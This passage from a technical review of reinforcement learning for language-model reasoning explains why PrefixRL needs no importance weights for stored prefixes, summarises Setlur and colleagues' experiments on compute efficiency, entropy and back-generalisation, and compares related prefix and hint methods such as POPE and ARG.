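Tuning the width of the ordinary range achieved most of the improvement, and the remaining 0.8-point difference is within the noise. The full KL divergence did worst, although it is closest to what trust-region theory recommends. Wu and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.07 for it and for the single-token estimate, but that threshold is a different restriction when it applies to an average over all tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that measuring the full divergence is a bad idea, and it doesn't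 contradict Qi and colleagues' results with other measures and thresholds.

### Why prefixed problems need no ratio for the stored text

PrefixRL also trains on text that the current policy would rarely write, yet it needs no importance weights for that text. It treats the stored prefix as part of the prompt. If z is the prefix, the model samples a completion y from π(· | x, z), and the gradient of the success rate on this prefixed problem is

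average of r × ∇log π(y | x, z), with y drawn from π(· | x, z)

The average is over completions only. PrefixRL masks the gradient on the prefix, so the stored tokens affect the update only as context. The formula does not depend on the probability of generating z, so it does not require computing a ratio between π and μ.

Treating the whole text as a sampled response would require an importance weight. If the current policy gives the tokens of a 1,000-token prefix an average log-probability of −0.2, and μ produces the prefix with probability 1, the exact weight is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the example would contribute almost nothing. If the weight were dropped but the gradient on the prefix kept, training would make the stored prefix more likely whenever a completion beat the baseline and less likely whenever a completion fell short, even if the prefix was correct.

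The masked gradient is exact for a training set that includes prefixed problems, and Setlur and colleagues showed that these problems do not change the goal, which justifies adding them. The completions may still need the corrections described above, because they can come from an out-of-date policy or from a program that computes slightly different probabilities. Completions are also shorter than full responses, so small differences per token compound less. If the prefix is 4,000 tokens of a 5,000-token solution, a ratio of 1.001 per token multiplies to 2.7 over the remaining 1,000 tokens, compared with 148 over all 5,000.

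## Experiments with prefixes of stored solutions

Setlur and colleagues tested PrefixRL on 1,000 mathematics problems, each of which a Llama model had failed 512 times. After training, the model's success rate on these problems was more than three times that of the best competing method with the same compute. Training only on prefixed problems also raised accuracy on the original problems, which the theorem does not explain.

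### Models, problems and baselines

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Llama does not normally write long chains of reasoning, so Setlur and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of them. They used the same 1,000 problems for both models. They judged difficulty by Llama's failures, so the set may have been easier for Qwen.

Each model then attempted every problem repeatedly until it produced one correct solution. Cutting each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length gave 3,000 prefixed problems to train on alongside the originals. Each update was a REINFORCE step on 128 prompts with eight responses each. The baseline was the mean reward of the eight responses to the same prompt, and there was no KL penalty.

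If all prompts came up equally often, each original problem appeared about 13 times in 400 updates, for about 100 attempts in total. Llama had already failed 512 attempts at each problem, so at first nearly all its rewards must have come from the prefixed versions.

The competing methods were:

- standard reinforcement learning on the original problems, with 8 or 64 responses to each
- fine-tuning on the stored solutions, followed by standard reinforcement learning
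- reinforcement learning that also trains on the stored solutions, with importance weights
- LUFFY, which puts one stored solution into each group of eight responses

Importance weighting gives little weight to rare solutions. At the start of training, the exact weight of a stored solution is the base model's success rate on that problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a stored solution to it counts a thousandth as much as a fresh response.

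Setlur and colleagues compared the methods by total compute, including the search for stored solutions. They counted two operations per parameter for each generated token and six more if the token was used in an update. A response generated only for the search therefore uses a quarter of the compute of a training response of the same length. At that rate, a million search responses use about 60% as much compute as a training run of 410,000 responses.

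### Accuracy for the same compute

The strongest baseline was fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. PrefixRL matched its accuracy on the original training problems with about half the compute for Llama, and was 2.2 times as efficient for Qwen. PrefixRL's final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher for Llama and more than 30 points higher for Qwen. The Llama gain also tripled the baseline's accuracy, which implies about 20% for the baseline and 65% for PrefixRL.

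On AIME 2025, which was not part of the training set, Setlur and colleagues report that PrefixRL improved Llama's pass@1 "from 38.2 to 61.3". (Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.) They do not say which model scored 38.2. It was most likely the base model or the one trained with standard reinforcement learning. It can hardly be the strongest fine-tuning baseline, because they report that PrefixRL beat that baseline by only 12 points, which implies a score of about 49. They also do not say which model scored 29.2 on HMMT 2025, another competition, where PrefixRL reached 49.4.

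The 12-point difference is therefore the better measure of what prefixes add to existing uses of stored solutions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 12 points is fewer than four problems. Setlur and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each problem, which removes most of the sampling noise, but a different set of 30 problems could give a noticeably different result.

The gap on AIME widened with more attempts, to 18 points at k = 8 and 28 points at k = 64. This suggests that PrefixRL helped the model solve new problems, since the gap should have narrowed if the model had only become more consistent on problems it could already solve. On the training problems, pass@32 kept rising with PrefixRL but levelled off with the other methods. With standard reinforcement learning, the model mastered a small group of problems, presumably those it had solved early by luck, and made little progress on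 the rest.

### Entropy and gradient noise

Fine-tuning on 1,000 stored solutions made the model's output much less varied. The average entropy of its next-token distribution fell sharply and then kept falling during reinforcement learning, to as low as 0.01. Pass@64 began to drop after about 100 updates. PrefixRL preserved most of the entropy, as expected of a method that never trains the model to reproduce a stored solution.

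PrefixRL's gradients also had a larger average and a smaller standard deviation than those of standard or importance-weighted reinforcement learning. More groups contained both correct and incorrect responses, and the model sampled fewer than half as many tokens per batch because, for most solutions, it only had to write the part after the prefix.

These measurements have two limitations. First, Setlur and colleagues estimated the standard deviation from a moving average over successive updates, so their estimate includes real changes in the gradient as the policy improves. Second, adding prefixed problems to the original ones changes the gradient, so a less noisy estimate of the mixture's gradient is not necessarily a better estimate of the gradient for the original problems alone.

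Qwen's solutions worked well for Llama, but Llama's solutions helped Qwen noticeably less and took more compute to find. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's solutions contain more useful intermediate steps.

### Back-generalisation

Setlur and colleagues use the term *back-generalisation* for improvement on original problems after training only on their prefixed versions.

Part of this improvement is expected, because a model that has learned to finish a solution from some intermediate point will succeed whenever it reaches that point unaided. This effect is called *stitching*, and it can be small. Suppose a policy starts out uniform and must produce a hidden string of 30 binary symbols, and training perfects every symbol after the first 12. If each state has its own parameters, the policy still chooses the first 12 at random, so its success rate rises from about one in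 a billion to one in 4,096 and stays there.

A language model uses the same parameters throughout a solution, so training on the end of a solution can also change how the model begins one. To measure this, Setlur and colleagues trained Llama only on prefixes within a chosen range of lengths and then tested it on prefixes of every length, including none. When the range included fairly short prefixes, accuracy rose first on prefixes with lengths near that range, then on shorter prefixes and finally on the original problems. When the range included only very long prefixes, accuracy on the original problems rose more slowly, but the gain was measurable after 800 updates. When the very long prefixes came from Qwen, the gain was still weak after 800 updates.

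A smaller experiment trained the model on prefixes of a single solution and tracked keywords in its responses. More than half of the prefixes for one problem mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in about 90% of its responses. During training, the model gradually used that theorem less and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which at first had appeared in fewer than 2% of responses. Although the model had never trained on the original problem, the openings of its responses to that problem changed in the same way, which stitching cannot explain.

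### A solved problem as the prefix

Setlur and colleagues also used a complete solution to one problem as the prefix for another. One problem is about how many games each team in a league can play, and a related one is about friendships among 300 people. Both concern how many connections each point in a network can have. The table gives pass@4 after 100 updates.

| Problem trained on | Solved problem in the prompt | League problem | Friendship problem |
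|---|---|---|---|
| League | none | 18% | 1% |
| Friendship | none | 2% | 15% |
| League | friendship | 63% | 60% |
| Friendship | league | 55% | 59% |

In the third row, the 63% is less surprising than the 60%, because a worked solution to a similar problem gives the model a method to try. The 60% is the accuracy on the friendship problem, which the model never trained on. It had only seen that problem's solution as context while working on the league problem. When the context instead held the solution to an unrelated geometry problem, accuracy on the friendship problem was 13%, about the same as with no solved problem.

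The model had not simply memorised the friendship solution, since that text became only slightly more likely during training and the model preferred a different correct solution. It may still have picked up the key idea or the final answer from the context. The experiment also involved only three problems, and their initial difficulty is unclear. The main text gives a pass@32 below 1%, while an appendix lists pass@16 values of 0.063 to 0.119, which are consistent with the main text only if they are percentages.

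Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, propose a mechanism for the transfer. Models that reason at length often go back and restate earlier steps. When they do so after a prefix, they pass through states similar to those they reach without one, so rewards in those states affect both cases. To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the partial solution. Compared with the usual instruction, the model solved more problems with a prefix but had a lower pass@32 on the original problems. This supports the mechanism, although the new instruction may also have made training prompts less like test prompts.

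### What the runs say about the theorem

The results support training on prefixed problems, but they are weak evidence for the theorem because the runs used a fixed set of prefixes and REINFORCE without a critic instead of the algorithm the theorem covers.

The fixed prefixes make the biggest difference. No prefix ended in the first 40% of a solution, so training could not work backwards to the start one position at a time. For a 10,000-token solution, that leaves 4,000 tokens between the original problem and the nearest prefix. A tabular policy would have to generate those tokens without help from a prefix, so the runs' success probably depended on shared parameters. Setlur and colleagues say their theory does not explain back-generalisation.

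The bound is also too loose for these runs to contradict. With 1,024 responses per update and the earlier assumption that log|F| is 50, the critic's term alone is about 11, and no gap can exceed 1. An experiment could still check whether the gap changes with each quantity in the proportions the bound suggests:

- **Divergence.** Train on the same problems with several sets of stored solutions, equally long and equally good but more or less likely under the base model. The number of iterations needed for a given gap should grow in proportion to KL(μ‖π₀).
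- **Iterations.** With very large batches, quadrupling T should roughly halve the gap.
- **Samples.** With enough iterations, quadrupling N should roughly halve what remains of the gap.
- **Length.** If the missing factor of H matters in practice, longer solutions should need more iterations even when their total divergence is the same.

Such an experiment would have to use a fitted critic and measure its error along the stored solutions. Otherwise, a failure to match the proportions could be due to the change of algorithm. The existing runs do not separate these effects, because every PrefixRL run used eight responses per prompt, and switching from Llama's solutions to Qwen's changed both their quality and their divergence.

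### Competing prefix and hint methods

*POPE* uses the method closest to PrefixRL, but takes its prefixes from human-written solutions. Qu and colleagues try several evenly spaced prefixes and keep the shortest one from which the base model succeeds at least once. They then train on equal numbers of original and prefixed problems. Their best results on competition benchmarks were a pass@1 of 58% and a pass@16 of 83%, compared with 48% and 77% for the base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Setlur is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent replication. The comparison with the base model overstates what the prefixes add, because ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have raised the scores too.

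*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how long a prefix should be. Its method, ARG, is used only when all eight responses to a problem fail. The model then continues from prefixes of a stored solution, and correct results replace some of the failed responses. If none of these continuations is correct, the stored solution replaces one failed response.

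They measure how far the resulting training text is from the model's own correct responses. If r is the stored solution, p the model's success rate, S the negative log-probability of the part of r after the prefix, and d the probability that the model finishes correctly in a different way, the KL divergence is

log(p/π(r)) − d × S + (1 − d) log(1 − d)

The last term is never below −0.37, so the best prefix is roughly the one with the largest d × S. For the earlier 5,000-token solution with a divergence of 1,000 nats, the first term is 993. Suppose a prefix containing 60% of the solution leaves 400 nats and succeeds half the time, while a 90% prefix leaves 100 nats and succeeds 90% of the time. The divergences are then 793 and 903, so the shorter prefix is better even though it fails more often. This calculation matters more for ARG than for PrefixRL, because ARG also trains the model to produce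 the prefix.

Wang and colleagues compared ARG with other methods on five mathematics competitions. The table gives pass@12 in per cent. It does not include PrefixRL, so BREAD is the closest substitute. SAGE, from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses written hints of increasing detail instead of prefixes.

| Method | Role of the stored solution | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
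|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| SAGE | source of hints | 62.7 | 66.0 |
| LUFFY | training target | 64.7 | 67.3 |
| BREAD | prefix | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| ARG | prefix and training target | 67.3 | 70.0 |

The competitions have 150 problems, so ARG solved one more than BREAD with the smaller model and four more with the larger. It solved five and eleven more than GRPO, respectively. Inserting only the stored solution into failed groups gave 56.7% on the smaller model, well below GRPO. But using the extra attempts on the original problem, with no stored text, also scored below GRPO, at 60.0%. It is hard to see why more of the model's own correct responses would hurt, so gaps of a few points may be noise.

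*From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) studies agents that find, clean, heat and move objects. Training these agents directly on a teacher's opening actions consistently worked better than using those actions only as context, which is how PrefixRL uses its prefixes. An agent's actions may be easier to imitate than thousands of tokens of another model's reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust prefix lengths during training. ARG updates its preferred lengths continually. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), which applies prefixes to product recommendation, chooses each length once before training and argues that constant adjustment keeps shifting the model's training toward unstable hard cases. With its fixed prefixes, the share of groups in which all rewards were equal ended at about 12% and 17% on two tasks.

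The stored text can also come from the model being trained. *PROS* reuses promising openings from the model's earlier responses to save compute. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) similarly reuses promising openings for hard problems and adds unhelpful ones to easy problems, so that both kinds produce a mix of successes and failures. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large model by attaching the first part of a chain of reasoning to hard questions and reducing these hints over time.

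A model that solves a problem with a hint may still fail without one. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to write hints, favouring those that lead to solutions the first model could plausibly have found without help.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports a clear case in which gains from training with a hint did not carry over to prompts without it. The hint, which set up the problem, appeared in every prompt at first and in none by the end of 60 updates. Responses with the hint did better early in training, but this benefit disappeared on new problems, where text with no useful content worked just as well. On 59 problems that the model had begun to solve thanks to the hint, correct responses with the hint established 62 of 68 disputed steps, while late responses without it established only 12 of 57. The result does not directly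 contradict back-generalisation, because the hint was not the opening of a full solution and the training was much shorter than PrefixRL's 400 updates.
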